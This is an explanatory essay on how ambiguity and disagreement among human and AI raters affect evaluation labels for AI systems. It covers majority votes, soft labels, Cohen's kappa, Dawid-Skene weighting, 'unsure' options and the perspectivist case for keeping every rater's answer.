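# Recording ambiguity and disagreement in the labels used to evaluate AI

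## What a label records and why raters disagree

People who build or test AI systems often use human judgement to evaluate them. They ask people whether a chatbot's reply is helpful, accurate or toxic, and combine many such answers into a score for the system. Each answer is called a label, producing labels is called annotation, and the person or AI system that produces them is called a rater. Raters often disagree about the same reply, and sometimes a single rater finds more than one answer reasonable, but the score alone doesn't show either.

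Suppose a chatbot tells a user, "Only an amateur would do that." Ten raters read the reply and answer yes or no to one question, "Is this reply toxic?" Six answer yes and four answer no.

### From a question to a score

The chatbot's reply is the item, the single thing the raters judge. The evaluators choose the annotation scheme, which consists of the wording of the question, the answer options, the instructions and the form in which the answers are stored. The scheme in the example uses forced choice, meaning each rater must pick exactly one option. Its instructions may or may not define "toxic". *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) defines it as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to drive someone out of a discussion.

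Adjudication turns several raters' answers into a final label. If the evaluators take a majority vote of the ten answers, the reply is labelled "toxic" by six to four. This becomes its gold label, the one answer that counts as correct when anyone scores a system. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) reserves "gold label" for a trusted reference answer, often from an expert, and calls the pooled answer of ordinary raters a "silver label". In practice, a six-to-four majority serves as the gold label once someone scores a system against it. Instead of taking a majority vote, the evaluators could store a soft label, which gives each option a share or probability, here 0.6 for yes and 0.4 for no.

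Suppose the chatbot produced 200 replies and 30 of them received the gold label "toxic", 12 of those by six votes to four. The evaluators would publish a toxicity rate of 15 per cent. A team that required at least seven votes out of ten would publish 9 per cent from the same votes, and neither team would have made a mistake.

Real projects follow the same process with extra steps. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) studied how safely chatbots answer users who show signs of psychosis. With the help of psychologists and psychiatrists, they wrote seven yes/no questions, such as whether the reply validates the user's delusion. They tried the questions on three practice cases and reworded the ones on which raters agreed poorly. Two raters then answered all seven questions for 64 chatbot replies, making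 448 judgements each. The gold label was their shared answer where they agreed and, where they differed, a consensus rating they chose after going over the case together.

Information can also be lost before adjudication starts. Civil Comments is a public collection of about two million comments from news sites. Crowd workers, usually up to ten per comment, rated each comment as very toxic, toxic, hard to say or not toxic. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) describes a yes/no version that combines "very toxic" with "toxic" and "hard to say" with "not toxic", so a worker who could not decide is recorded as having rated the comment not toxic.

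### When the rater is a language model

An AI judge is a language model that does a human rater's job. It receives the instructions, the item and the options, and returns a label. It is cheap and fast, so it can label far more replies than a panel of people could, but evaluators first have to check whether its labels are good. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual check, called meta-evaluation. Evaluators collect several human ratings for each item in a trial set, reduce them to one gold label per item, and measure how closely the judge's labels match.

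This makes the judge's score depend on the adjudication rule. A judge that answers "no" to the amateur reply is marked wrong, although four of the ten people gave the same answer. The effect can be large. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of AI judges in medicine, reports a study in which one judge agreed with at least one expert on 83 per cent of cases but with the majority of experts on only 51 per cent. Matching any one expert is easier, but the two figures would still give readers quite different impressions of the same judge.

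### Five sources of a split vote

Harvey and colleagues reviewed the literature and interviewed people who run annotation projects, then named five sources of annotation problems. Any of these could have caused the six-to-four vote.

The simplest reason for disagreement is error, meaning that a rater did not follow the instructions. A tired rater might click the wrong button, or a rater might look for swear words, find none and answer "no" without considering the sentence as a whole. The people Harvey and colleagues interviewed mostly had in mind good-faith mistakes caused by tiredness or by shortcuts like judging by keywords, rather than deliberate cheating.

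Harvey and colleagues use "ambiguity" to mean that the instructions do not contain enough information to settle the answer. If the evaluators wrote only "Is this reply toxic?", each rater must decide alone whether condescension counts or only an open insult does. The definition that Goyal and colleagues use only partly resolves this. "Only an amateur would do that" is arguably disrespectful, but it is unclear whether it is likely to make someone leave a discussion when the discussion is with a chatbot and the user still needs the answer. Two careful raters could apply the definition faithfully and still disagree about that.

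Impossibility means that the item lacks the information needed to label it. The ten raters saw the chatbot's sentence but not the message it answered. The reply is blunt but fair if the user had asked whether a professional electrician would ever leave out the earth wire, and a put-down if the user had just admitted leaving it out. Rewriting the instructions won't help a rater who cannot see the user's message. Civil Comments has the same problem on a large scale. Many of its comments reply to other comments, which the annotators could not see, according to the dataset notes of TensorFlow, a machine learning library. Researchers later labelled a subset of about 10,000 with the earlier comment in view.

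Raters may still disagree when they have the missing message and a precise definition, because the question may be subjective, meaning that the answer depends on the rater's own values, feelings or beliefs. For example, two raters can both understand the question, but one thinks a novice deserves gentleness and the other thinks someone who might electrocute himself first deserves a harsh warning.

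A rater identity problem occurs when the wrong population answers. Suppose the evaluators want to know how beginners take the reply, and three of the ten raters are master electricians. Or suppose one rater pasted the question into a language model and copied the result. Harvey and colleagues give a similar example, in which AI answers a question about human preferences. Such answers may be careful and still not measure what the evaluators set out to measure. Goyal and colleagues had three groups of Americans rate the same comments: African American raters, LGBTQ raters, and raters who identified as neither. They found that the rater's identity made a statistically significant difference to the toxicity labels. Such a difference looks much like subjectivity until the evaluators decide whose judgement they want, and only then does it become an identity problem in Harvey and colleagues' sense.

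Several of these causes can affect the same vote. Of the four raters who answered "no", one may have misclicked, two may have thought that only open insults count, and one may not mind the phrase. Researchers use the term human label variation for differences between raters that are not mistakes, which includes the last rater's answer but not the misclick.

Evaluators need to know the source of a disagreement because the fixes differ. More training helps with misclicks. Clearer instructions help with the two raters who guessed at the meaning of "toxic". If context is missing, evaluators have to show the user's message or drop the item. For subjectivity, Harvey and colleagues again suggest better instructions and a refined set of options. That can work, but if evaluators tell raters to always count condescension as toxic, they have answered the value question themselves and the raters are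 only applying that answer.

### Ten sure raters, or ten unsure ones

In most of these cases each rater had one answer in mind. Guerdan and colleagues describe a different case, in which a single rater finds two answers to an item correct, depending on how the rater reads the instructions or what context they imagine. They call this rating indeterminacy. The everyday word is ambiguity, in a wider sense than Harvey and colleagues give it. An item is ambiguous in this sense when it or its instructions allow more than one reasonable answer, even for one person working alone. Disagreement means that different people gave different answers to the same item.

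Ambiguity and disagreement can each occur without the other. If six raters are certain that the amateur reply is toxic and four are certain that it is not, they disagree, but none of them finds it ambiguous. Alternatively, all ten might think that both answers are defensible. If each leans slightly towards "yes" when forced to choose, the record shows a unanimous vote on an item that nobody found clear. If six choose "yes" and four choose "no", the record shows the same six-to-four split that the certain raters produced, and no analysis of those ten answers can distinguish the two cases.

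Forced choice loses a rater's doubt when the label is collected. Evaluators who want to record that doubt have to let raters express it, for instance by collecting a response set, which is all the options that one rater considers reasonable. For a yes-or-no question, an unsure rater's response set would contain both "yes" and "no".

A record is contradictory when it contains support both for and against the same answer. A rater might note that the amateur reply belittles the user, which supports "toxic", and that it warns the user off a dangerous shortcut in ordinary workshop language, which counts against that label. The rater may well have reached a firm verdict after weighing the two.

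### What Cohen's kappa measures

When evaluators report disagreement at all, they tend to report how much there was. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters gave the same answer. But two raters who say "no" to nearly everything will agree most of the time even if they never look at the items. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, tries to correct for this.

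Take two raters who each label 100 replies as toxic or not.

| | Rater B: yes | Rater B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: yes | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Rater A: no | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 20 + 60 = 80 replies, so the observed agreement is 0.80. To get the chance agreement, imagine that each rater keeps the same habits, "yes" 30 per cent of the time and "no" 70 per cent, but hands the answers out at random. Both would say "yes" on 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09 of the replies and both would say "no" on 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49, which makes 0.58 in all. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the most that two raters could achieve above chance:

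κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. The correction for chance is largest when one answer is rare. If the two raters had agreed on 2 toxic replies and 78 harmless ones, again with 10 splits each way, the observed agreement would still be 0.80, but agreement by chance would be 0.79 and kappa would fall to about 0.05. Reese and colleagues chose kappa because they expected mostly "no" answers from their AI judges.

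Their two human raters reached a kappa of 0.80 with each other. Against the consensus labels, the three AI judges reached 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56. The human figure gives some idea of how well a judge could be expected to do. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which evaluates undesirable behaviour in AI systems, compares the two kinds of agreement directly. Its AI judge matched individual human raters 86.7 per cent of the time (kappa 0.71), and pairs of humans matched each other 88.9 per cent of the time (kappa 0.76). The human figure rests on only 90 comparisons, so the small gap is weak evidence of a real difference.

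Kappas from different studies are hard to compare. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 AI judges. On MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers with human preferences, they found 85 per cent raw agreement but a kappa of only about 0.48. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that can hardly explain all of it, since 85 per cent agreement gives a kappa of 0.70 when two options are used equally often. Their raw figure excludes the pairs that the human raters called a tie, while their kappa apparently includes them, so the two numbers seem to describe different sets of items. Their warning against trusting raw agreement still holds.

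A more basic limit of kappa is that it can't show why raters disagree, because it is calculated only from the four counts in the table. Different causes could produce the same table and the same kappa of 0.52. Each rater may have carelessly clicked "yes" on ten harmless replies, which would account for the 20 split replies. The instructions may not have mentioned sarcasm or condescension, and Rater A counted only sarcasm as toxic while Rater B counted only condescension. The raters may have guessed because they couldn't see the users' messages, or they may have had different ideas of rudeness. Rater B may also have been a language model standing in for a person.

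Kappa can even rise when the disagreements all run in one direction. Suppose Rater A says "yes" and Rater B says "no" on all 20 of the split replies. Kappa is then about 0.55, slightly higher than before, even though this one-sided pattern suggests that the raters are applying different standards, which an evaluator would want to investigate.

Breaking the figure down by question makes it easier to see where the problem lies. In Reese and colleagues' breakdown, the best AI judge matched the consensus perfectly on whether a reply failed to suggest professional help. On whether a reply embellished the user's delusion, the majority vote of the three judges reached only 0.34. Reese and colleagues suspect that "embellish" is too abstract to define precisely. They may be right, but the 0.34 only showed which question to examine, and they reached their explanation by thinking about its wording.

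Raters can agree because they all misread the instructions in the same way, and Harvey and colleagues warn against taking agreement as evidence that labels are correct. The same caution applies when a rater is consistent with itself. Norman and colleagues found that two AI judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave almost identical verdicts when they judged the same pairs of answers again, but also noticeably favoured answers because of the position in which they appeared.

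### What an outsider can check

Someone outside the project needs more than a kappa to decide whether to believe the 15 per cent toxicity rate. A score is auditable if that person can use the record behind it to trace the score to individual judgements, recompute it, and see why the evaluators decided contested items as they did.

If the evaluators publish only the gold label for the amateur reply, an outsider can add up the gold labels and get 15 per cent, but cannot tell that four raters dissented. If they publish all ten answers and the majority rule, the outsider can trace the label to the raters, recompute it, and try the seven-vote rule, which gives 9 per cent. The third test still fails, because the answers and the rule do not show whether the four dissenters misclicked, read "toxic" narrowly or missed the user's message. Without that information, the outsider cannot judge whether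 "toxic" was a sensible label for the reply.

Civil Comments shows the difference between the first two tests and the third. Its standard release gives the fraction of annotators who called each comment toxic. A fraction of 0.6 shows that the annotators split, but not who was on which side or whether the same few people dissent repeatedly. Jigsaw, the Google unit behind the toxicity labels, later released the individual annotations of almost 9,000 raters, as VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* reported. An outsider can use those to trace a fraction to separate answers and recalculate it, but the answers alone don't give the raters' reasons. In a consensus rating like the one Reese and colleagues used, by contrast, two people discussed each contested case and had reasons for their decision, but the final yes or no doesn't include them.

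Each extra detail recorded in a label gives the reader something new to interpret. A soft label of 0.6 might reflect a divided public or a badly worded question, and a rater who marks "both answers reasonable" might have found real ambiguity or been in a hurry. Labels that record ambiguity, contradiction and disagreement might make the scores of AI systems easier to audit, or only harder to interpret. Some researchers would settle on one answer per item and document how they reached it. Others would keep every rater's answer, and others would have raters mark the ambiguity themselves.

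## The case for one final answer per item

One argument for settling on a single answer is that people often need one to use the labels. A content filter has to allow the amateur reply or block it, and a soft label of 0.6 doesn't determine which. Whoever runs the filter must pick a cut-off, which means choosing one answer anyway, but later and often where others can't see the choice. People scoring a benchmark, a fixed set of test items used to compare AI systems, must mark each answer right or wrong before they can add up a score.

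A definite label also helps an auditor hold a company accountable. If the company publishes "toxic" as the label for the amateur reply, along with the rule that produced it, a critic can argue that the company misapplied its rule or that the rule is a bad one. The critic would find it harder to show a mistake if the company published only that six in ten raters objected.

In *Interrater Disagreement Resolution*, Oortwijn, Ossenkoppele and Betti (2021) take the strictest position. They argue that disagreement between raters is a sign that someone designed or described the task badly, unless the researchers set out to collect different viewpoints. Other researchers have accepted a kappa of 0.68 as substantial agreement, but Oortwijn and colleagues want a kappa of 1 for any set of labels that will serve as the correct answers. They also object to the common practice of dropping items on which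 raters disagree, because it leaves the right answer unspecified for those items.

There is some evidence that careless work and poor instructions cause much of the disagreement. In one of Oortwijn and colleagues' test cases, a team rated articles from a history of philosophy journal on questions such as whether the article explained its choice of sources. The team then reviewed every disagreement and attributed 62 per cent to a rater scoring similar items inconsistently, 21 per cent to unclear instructions, 10 per cent to uneven expertise and 7 per cent to slips. This was a small academic team sorting its own disagreements about fairly factual questions, so the shares may be quite different for toxicity labels.

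The layout of the task can change the labels raters give. In *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), raters judged whether tweets contained hate speech or offensive language. When both questions were on one screen, they found hate speech in 41.3 per cent of the tweets and offensive language in 40.0 per cent. Splitting the questions over two screens changed the results significantly, and nobody would want to preserve that kind of variation as a difference of opinion.

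### Writing the answer into the rules

One remedy is to decide the difficult questions before the raters start. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive annotation, which asks raters for their own view, from prescriptive annotation, which asks them to apply one view set out in the guidelines. A researcher studying what different people find hateful needs descriptive labels, while a social media company training a model to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues don't think either is better in general, but they object to datasets whose makers never chose between them, so that the labels neither survey people's views nor apply one view consistently. Asking raters "Is this reply toxic?" without defining "toxic" would probably produce such a dataset.

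To show the contrast, they randomly assigned 60 raters to three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Only the question and the instructions differed between groups.

| Group | Question and instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
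| Control | The prescriptive question, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two raters. The control group is the most informative because its raters had a definition of hate speech, yet they agreed no better than the raters who gave their personal feelings, and they disagreed about much the same posts. A one-sentence definition, like the one that Goyal and colleagues use for toxicity, may therefore leave raters relying on their own judgement. The detailed guidelines raised agreement. Two hundred posts is a small sample, but the gap between 0.15 and 0.78 is too large to be due to chance.

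The experiment measured agreement, so it cannot show that the guidelines describe hate speech well. Someone had to choose the view they express. Röttger and colleagues consider the visibility of this choice an advantage, since people can read the guidelines and challenge them. Disagreement between raters is also easier to act on in a prescriptive project, because either a rater misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines have a gap, and the project's managers can find out which.

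Closing the gaps in guidelines takes a lot of work. The guidelines for Facebook's moderators, which a whistleblower shared in 2021, ran to 300 pages. Raters need training and time to use such a document, and Röttger and colleagues concede that some cases will always fall outside it, as some fall outside even long legal definitions of hate speech.

Publishing the guidelines doesn't show which of them decided a particular item, either. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that raters usually don't record this, and proposes storing the relevant guidelines with each label. The entry for the amateur reply might then read "toxic, rule 4", and an outsider could look up rule 4 and see that it covers condescension. That would supply much of the reasoning missing from a bare list of votes.

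### Talking until the raters agree

Guidelines miss cases that nobody foresaw, and discussion between raters is one way to find them. Oortwijn and colleagues set out a six-step procedure.

0. The researchers settle their research question and derive the annotation task from it.
1. They write down the task and the guidelines. They may improve the guidelines later, but if the task itself changes, everyone starts again.
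2. The raters agree on what the key concepts mean. Nobody labels anything until they do.
3. Each rater labels the items alone.
4. The raters compare their labels and pick out the conflicts.
5. They find the cause of each conflict and resolve it.

The remedy in step 5 depends on the cause of the disagreement. A rater who made a slip corrects it, and a rater who scored two equivalent items differently reconsiders them. If the instructions were unclear, the team returns to step 1 or 2 and may have to relabel even items everyone agreed on, since raters could have reached the same answer from different readings of the instructions. If some raters lacked background knowledge, the team returns to step 2. If raters share the same concepts but still read a passage differently, each gives reasons and tries to persuade the others.

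Oortwijn and colleagues describe a team that used the whole procedure on the writings of the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. The raters scored paragraphs for how much evidence they contained about Quine's theory of knowledge. Their kappa was about 0.65 after step 3 and 1 after step 5. The final figure means little by itself, because the raters kept going until they agreed, but their discussion also produced new rules. For example, they had disagreed about some paragraphs in which Quine only reported other philosophers' views, so the team added a guideline that such paragraphs count as no evidence. Anyone who checks the labels later can apply that guideline too.

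The team that rated journal articles had skipped step 2. The raters' kappa was 0.71 overall but only 0.45 on two questions about "wide-scope" historical claims, because they had different ideas of how wide a claim had to be to qualify.

If discussion doesn't resolve every conflict, many projects let one senior person decide or take a majority vote. Oortwijn and colleagues call either choice appointing a "dictator" and advise strongly against it, because a forced decision hides the fault in the task. They would mark the item as unresolved and publish a report. By their standard, the six-to-four vote on the amateur reply should not have become a gold label. But they admit that their procedure is poorly suited to crowdsourcing platforms, where many labels come from.

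### Weighing raters by their error rates

Labels from raters who never meet can be combined into a better answer than a simple majority vote gives. A majority vote weights careless and careful raters equally, and on a close item, replacing one or two raters could flip the label and sometimes change which system ranks higher. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed an alternative for medical records, where several doctors might take the same patient's history and write down different things.

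Their difficulty was that nobody knew the true answers. To find out which raters are reliable, one needs the true answers, and to find the true answers, it helps to know which raters are reliable. The algorithm gets around this by starting from a rough guess and improving it:

1. Guess the true answer to each item, for instance from the shares of the vote.
2. Treat those guesses as correct and estimate each rater's error rates, meaning how often the rater says "no" when the answer is yes and "yes" when it is no. Estimate also how common each true answer is.
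3. Use the error rates to recalculate the probability of each answer for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle, then take the most probable answer as the label.

Step 3 uses Bayes' rule. The probability that the true answer is yes is proportional to

P(yes) × P(rater 1's answer | yes) × P(rater 2's answer | yes) × …

and the calculation for "no" has the same form.

Suppose one rater is right 90 per cent of the time, two others are right 60 per cent of the time, and yes and no are equally common as true answers. The better rater says "yes" and the other two say "no". If the true answer is yes, the chance of these three votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If it is no, the chance is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The odds are therefore 4 to 1 in favour of yes, a probability of 80 per cent, although the majority said no.

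The weights can also correct for bias. Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014), explain that a rater who leans towards "yes" still provides information once the algorithm has estimated the lean. A rater who says "yes" to nine items in ten regardless of the truth provides no information, so that rater's votes don't affect the answer. They applied the method to crowd workers' judgements of which dictionary sense a word had in a sentence, with up to 25 labels per item. The crowd labels cost less than half as much as labels from trained raters. Most of the resulting answers had a high estimated certainty, even for words on which the trained raters had often disagreed.

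### The objection to "unsure"

All three methods work best when raters commit to an answer. Defenders of a single answer object that raters may choose an "unsure" option to save effort, and that whoever uses the data must still decide what to do with the items marked "unsure".

The best-known evidence about effort comes from opinion surveys. *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues, 2002) analysed nine experiments in three household surveys. A "no opinion" option appealed most to people with the least education and people who put little effort into answering, and it became more popular later in the questionnaire. Omitting the option did not make answers worse, as measured by their consistency over time and their response to a change in the question. Krosnick and colleagues concluded that offering the option may keep researchers from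 measuring opinions that people do have.

A newer experiment complicates this. In *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, Elkjær and Wlezien (2024) put eight policy questions to 4,810 Americans online and gave a random group a "don't know" option. The option produced more non-answers, as in the older surveys, but barely changed the estimated balance of opinion on most questions. It had a larger effect on obscure issues, especially among people who knew little about politics, and Elkjær and Wlezien argue that such people guess when they don't have the option. One respondent wrote to them that an answer about the estate tax should count as "forced and therefore invalid". A rater who sees the amateur reply for the first time may be more like that respondent than like someone with a settled view on abortion.

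There is less evidence from labelling itself. In *Producing knowledge by admitting ignorance*, Torre, Nakayama and colleagues (2019) asked 94 volunteers to look at 31 pictures of a polluted canal in Brooklyn for five seconds each and say whether an object threatened the environment. On average, the volunteers chose "I don't know" for 10.6 per cent of the pictures. The rate ranged from zero on some pictures to 35 per cent on others, which suggests that they were responding to difficulty and not just clicking through. Counting "I don't know" as a third answer when measuring agreement improved accuracy if a label needed strong agreement to be accepted, but reduced it if a label needed little. Every volunteer could choose "I don't know", so the study can't show whether people would have tried harder without that option.

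Ties in comparisons between chatbots also seem to reflect judgement more than laziness. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two AI models. The median share of ties was 11.4 per cent across pairs of models, but 21.1 per cent where the two models were nearly equal. If voters had chosen ties out of laziness, the share would have varied less between pairs.

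The same data support the second complaint, because the analysts had to decide how to count ties. They tried dropping them, giving each model half a vote, and counting them against the first model. Including the ties shrank estimated margins that were already small. Still, an outsider who disagrees with the choice can redo the count, which would be impossible if voters could not record ties.

Some evaluators make raters choose and report good results. *SAM Audio* (2025), which presents a model for isolating sounds in recordings, had raters score two outputs side by side and added a tie-breaker question about which they preferred. Agreement improved, and the average gap between the two scores grew by about 0.15 points per item. That helps in detecting small differences between systems. But raters who had to name a winner may have adjusted their scores to match, so the larger gap may not be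 more accurate.

*Crowdsourcing with Unsure Option* warns that letting raters answer "unsure" can waste part of the budget, while *Active Learning from Crowds with Unsure Option* considers that answer safer than a label from a reluctant rater, which is more likely to mislead. Removing the option doesn't make a hurried rater careful, since clicking "yes" is just as quick, and the guess then looks like an opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) therefore recommends offering "unsure" and tracking how often raters use it, since a high rate may point to an ambiguous item or unclear criteria.

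Even Oortwijn and colleagues, who want full agreement, recommend an "ambiguous" score, because forcing a decision can lead to arbitrary labels. They would require the rater to name the source of the ambiguity, such as a word with two meanings. Having to give a reason also makes the option less attractive to raters who only want to finish quickly.

### When there may be no true answer

Dawid and Skene's algorithm assumes that every item has a true answer and, in its usual form, that raters make their mistakes independently of one another. Both assumptions fail if raters apply different values. Suppose the six raters who called the amateur reply toxic always object to condescension, and the four who disagreed never do. The algorithm cannot treat both standards as legitimate. If it accepts the six raters' label, it will estimate that the other four tend to overlook toxic replies.

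Suppose it estimates that the six are right 90 per cent of the time, and that the four catch only half of the toxic replies but pass 90 per cent of the harmless ones. Starting from even odds, the odds that the amateur reply is toxic are then 9⁶ × (5/9)⁴, or 50,625 to 1, which is near certainty even though the disagreement is about manners.

Raters who talk to each other can at least discover that they have different standards. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) tested whether discussion could resolve disagreements. Crowd workers first labelled short texts alone. Those who disagreed then discussed the text in an online chat of two or three people, and each chose a final label or voted "irresolvable". In one task, workers judged whether an Amazon review was sarcastic, with no formal definition of sarcasm. In the other, they judged whether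 a sentence expressed that a person had lived or died in a certain place, with an official definition of the relation on screen.

Across 308 groups, disagreement was harder to resolve when workers attributed it to subjectivity, a fuzzy definition or contradictory evidence in the text. Schaekermann and colleagues estimate that the odds of agreement were about one ninth as high in groups where everyone blamed subjectivity as in groups where nobody did. For fuzzy definitions and contradictory evidence, the odds were a little under a quarter as high. However, the workers gave these reasons after the discussion, and groups that had just failed to agree may have been more likely to call the case subjective, so the figures probably overstate how well one could predict the outcome beforehand.

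Discussion improved accuracy on 25 sentences from the place task that had known answers. Workers who only looked at a sentence again, or who saw that others disagreed but couldn't talk to them, did not improve. Those comparison groups had only about 25 people each, though. Discussion groups whose members thought the case needed more expertise were more likely to settle on a wrong answer.

Defenders of a single answer can reply by citing the workers' comments. Some workers in the place task said that looking up the definition of "lived in" had made the answer clear. In the sarcasm task, workers said the lack of instructions was an obstacle. A dispute that seems impossible to resolve may simply lack a rule. There may be no fact about whether someone who spent a summer in Rome "lived" there, but a guideline can settle the question by stating how long a stay has to be.

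An evaluator could do the same for the amateur reply by publishing a rule that condescension towards the user counts as toxic even when the advice is sound. An auditor can then check that the label follows from the rule. Someone who believes that careless novices need harsh warnings can challenge the rule openly, which is easier than disputing six anonymous votes. The rule also makes Dawid and Skene's first assumption reasonable again, because raters can be right or wrong about what the rule implies.

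But a rule can settle a question without measuring what people wanted to know. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) recount how researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, sorted television programmes by how violent they were. The researchers concentrated on getting their raters to agree, and they succeeded. But their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos*, a show of domestic mishaps, in the same category of violence as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done.

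Whether that matters depends on what the chatbot's toxicity rate is for. A company that wants to know how often its chatbot breaks company policy needs only the policy and raters who apply it correctly. If the company wants to know how users take the replies, a strict rule could make the raters agree on something the users don't believe. Kraus and Kroll would therefore remove disagreement from a task like counting how often the name Susan appears in a document. For a task like identifying sexist language, where people must draw on their own experience and beliefs, they would remove careless errors and keep the remaining disagreement.

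## The case for keeping every rater's answer

Some researchers would store every answer, including careful ones that lost the vote. They accept that someone may have to decide whether to block the amateur reply, but they don't want that decision built into the dataset, because it would erase the four "no" votes. They would keep a row for each judgement, with the item, a code for the rater and the answer. Anyone could then compute a majority vote or a soft label from those rows, which can't be recovered if only the majority vote is stored. Supporters call this approach perspectivism. Its workshop series in natural language processing (NLP), the field that studies how computers handle human language, is called NLPerspectives and held its *5th Workshop on Perspectivist Approaches to NLP* in May 2026.

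Perspectivists make two separate arguments. They say that disagreement carries information about the item, and that a majority vote erases minorities.

### Disagreement as information about the item

In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) argued against the belief that every item has one correct answer. They asked crowd workers which medical relations a sentence expresses. Workers readily agree that a sentence calling antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus says that antibiotics treat typhus. They split over a sentence saying that people used DDT against typhus-carrying insects when antibiotics were scarce, which only hints at the same relation. Aroyo and Welty treat the size of the split as a measure of how clearly the sentence expresses the relation. Giving both sentences the gold label "yes" discards that information.

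The same loss occurs with toxicity labels. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* describes two items whose most common label is "toxic", although raters lean towards that label much more clearly on one than on the other.

Basile and colleagues (2021) applied the argument to test sets in *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*. They pointed out that many items have more than one correct answer, and that raters often disagree even about items that have only one. They considered it a gross oversimplification to repair datasets by minimising disagreement, an approach close to one that Oortwijn and colleagues recommend.

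*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) introduces the term "human label variation" and argues that such variation affects how researchers collect data, train models and evaluate them. In a keynote the same year, Plank preferred "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the different views cannot all be right.

### Raters who lose every vote

Majority voting can exclude the views of a minority group of raters from the gold labels, even when the group votes consistently. Suppose three of the ten raters belong to a group that finds another 40 of the chatbot's 200 replies toxic, and none of the other seven agrees. Each of those replies gets only three votes out of ten, so the published toxicity rate stays at 15 per cent, although the three raters would put it at 35 per cent.

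The two arguments require different records. A soft label, like the fractions in Civil Comments, is enough to show how clear an item is, but it doesn't show whether the same people dissent each time. To show that, a dataset needs a persistent code for each rater and, preferably, some information about the rater's background.

Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, take the argument about minorities furthest. They say the field first discarded label variation as noise, then began to use it as a signal for building better systems. They want it to become a *Selbstzweck*, German for an end in itself, because it embodies the plurality of human values. On this view, evaluators should preserve variation even if doing so never improves a score. Experiments can't refute this claim, but Xu and colleagues concede that preserving variation takes money and computing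 power.

Supporters of keeping every answer also argue that a content filter can still get the single decision it needs. A court issues one binding ruling by majority vote and publishes the dissenting opinions alongside it. Evaluators could likewise label the amateur reply "toxic" for the filter and keep the four "no" votes on record. Most datasets would record less than a court does, however, because a dissenting judge gives reasons and a dissenting rater usually only clicks "no".

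Xu and colleagues focus mainly on preference datasets, which record which of several chatbot answers people think is better and are used to train models. They cite a study that found disagreement in more than 30 per cent of the examples in two such datasets. Yet the major public preference datasets either have one rater per example or combine the ratings into a single label. HelpSteer2, one of the two datasets in that study, originally included only the average of five raters' scores, but its makers later released the individual scores.

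Keeping every answer still leaves out the views of people who were never asked. Xu and colleagues compare building a dataset to running a survey, and recommend defining the target population first and recruiting raters by quota. They report that developers of major models have almost stopped describing their raters since 2022. Without that description, readers can't tell whose opinions a soft label of 0.6 represents.

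### A safety dataset with a hundred raters per conversation

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) presents a resource of this kind, called Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety. Raters from varied backgrounds read conversations between people and a chatbot and judged whether the chatbot's last reply was unsafe. In the smaller part, 123 raters each judged all 350 conversations. The larger part has 990 conversations in which people tried to provoke the chatbot. According to *SimBench* (2025), the larger part had 173 raters from the United States and India, and each question received 72 answers on average. Raters could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure", and the dataset records their country, age group, gender and education.

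In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan and colleagues (2023) analysed both parts and found that ethnicity and gender affected safety ratings in combination, with especially strong effects among South Asian and East Asian women. A study that compared only men with women, or only one ethnic group with another, could miss this. Like Goyal and colleagues' results on toxicity, this finding means that the choice of raters can change a safety score, though it doesn't show that everyone in a group thinks alike.

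### Splits that remain after a hundred answers

A six-to-four vote might reflect chance in which ten raters were chosen, in which case a much larger panel should come closer to agreement. The classic tests of this used natural language inference, a task in which raters read a context and decide whether a statement follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. Researchers once regarded the task as objective. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, give an example in which the context is "yeah i can believe that" and the statement is "I agree with what you said." Two of four raters answered that the statement follows from the context, and the other two that it neither follows from the context nor contradicts it.

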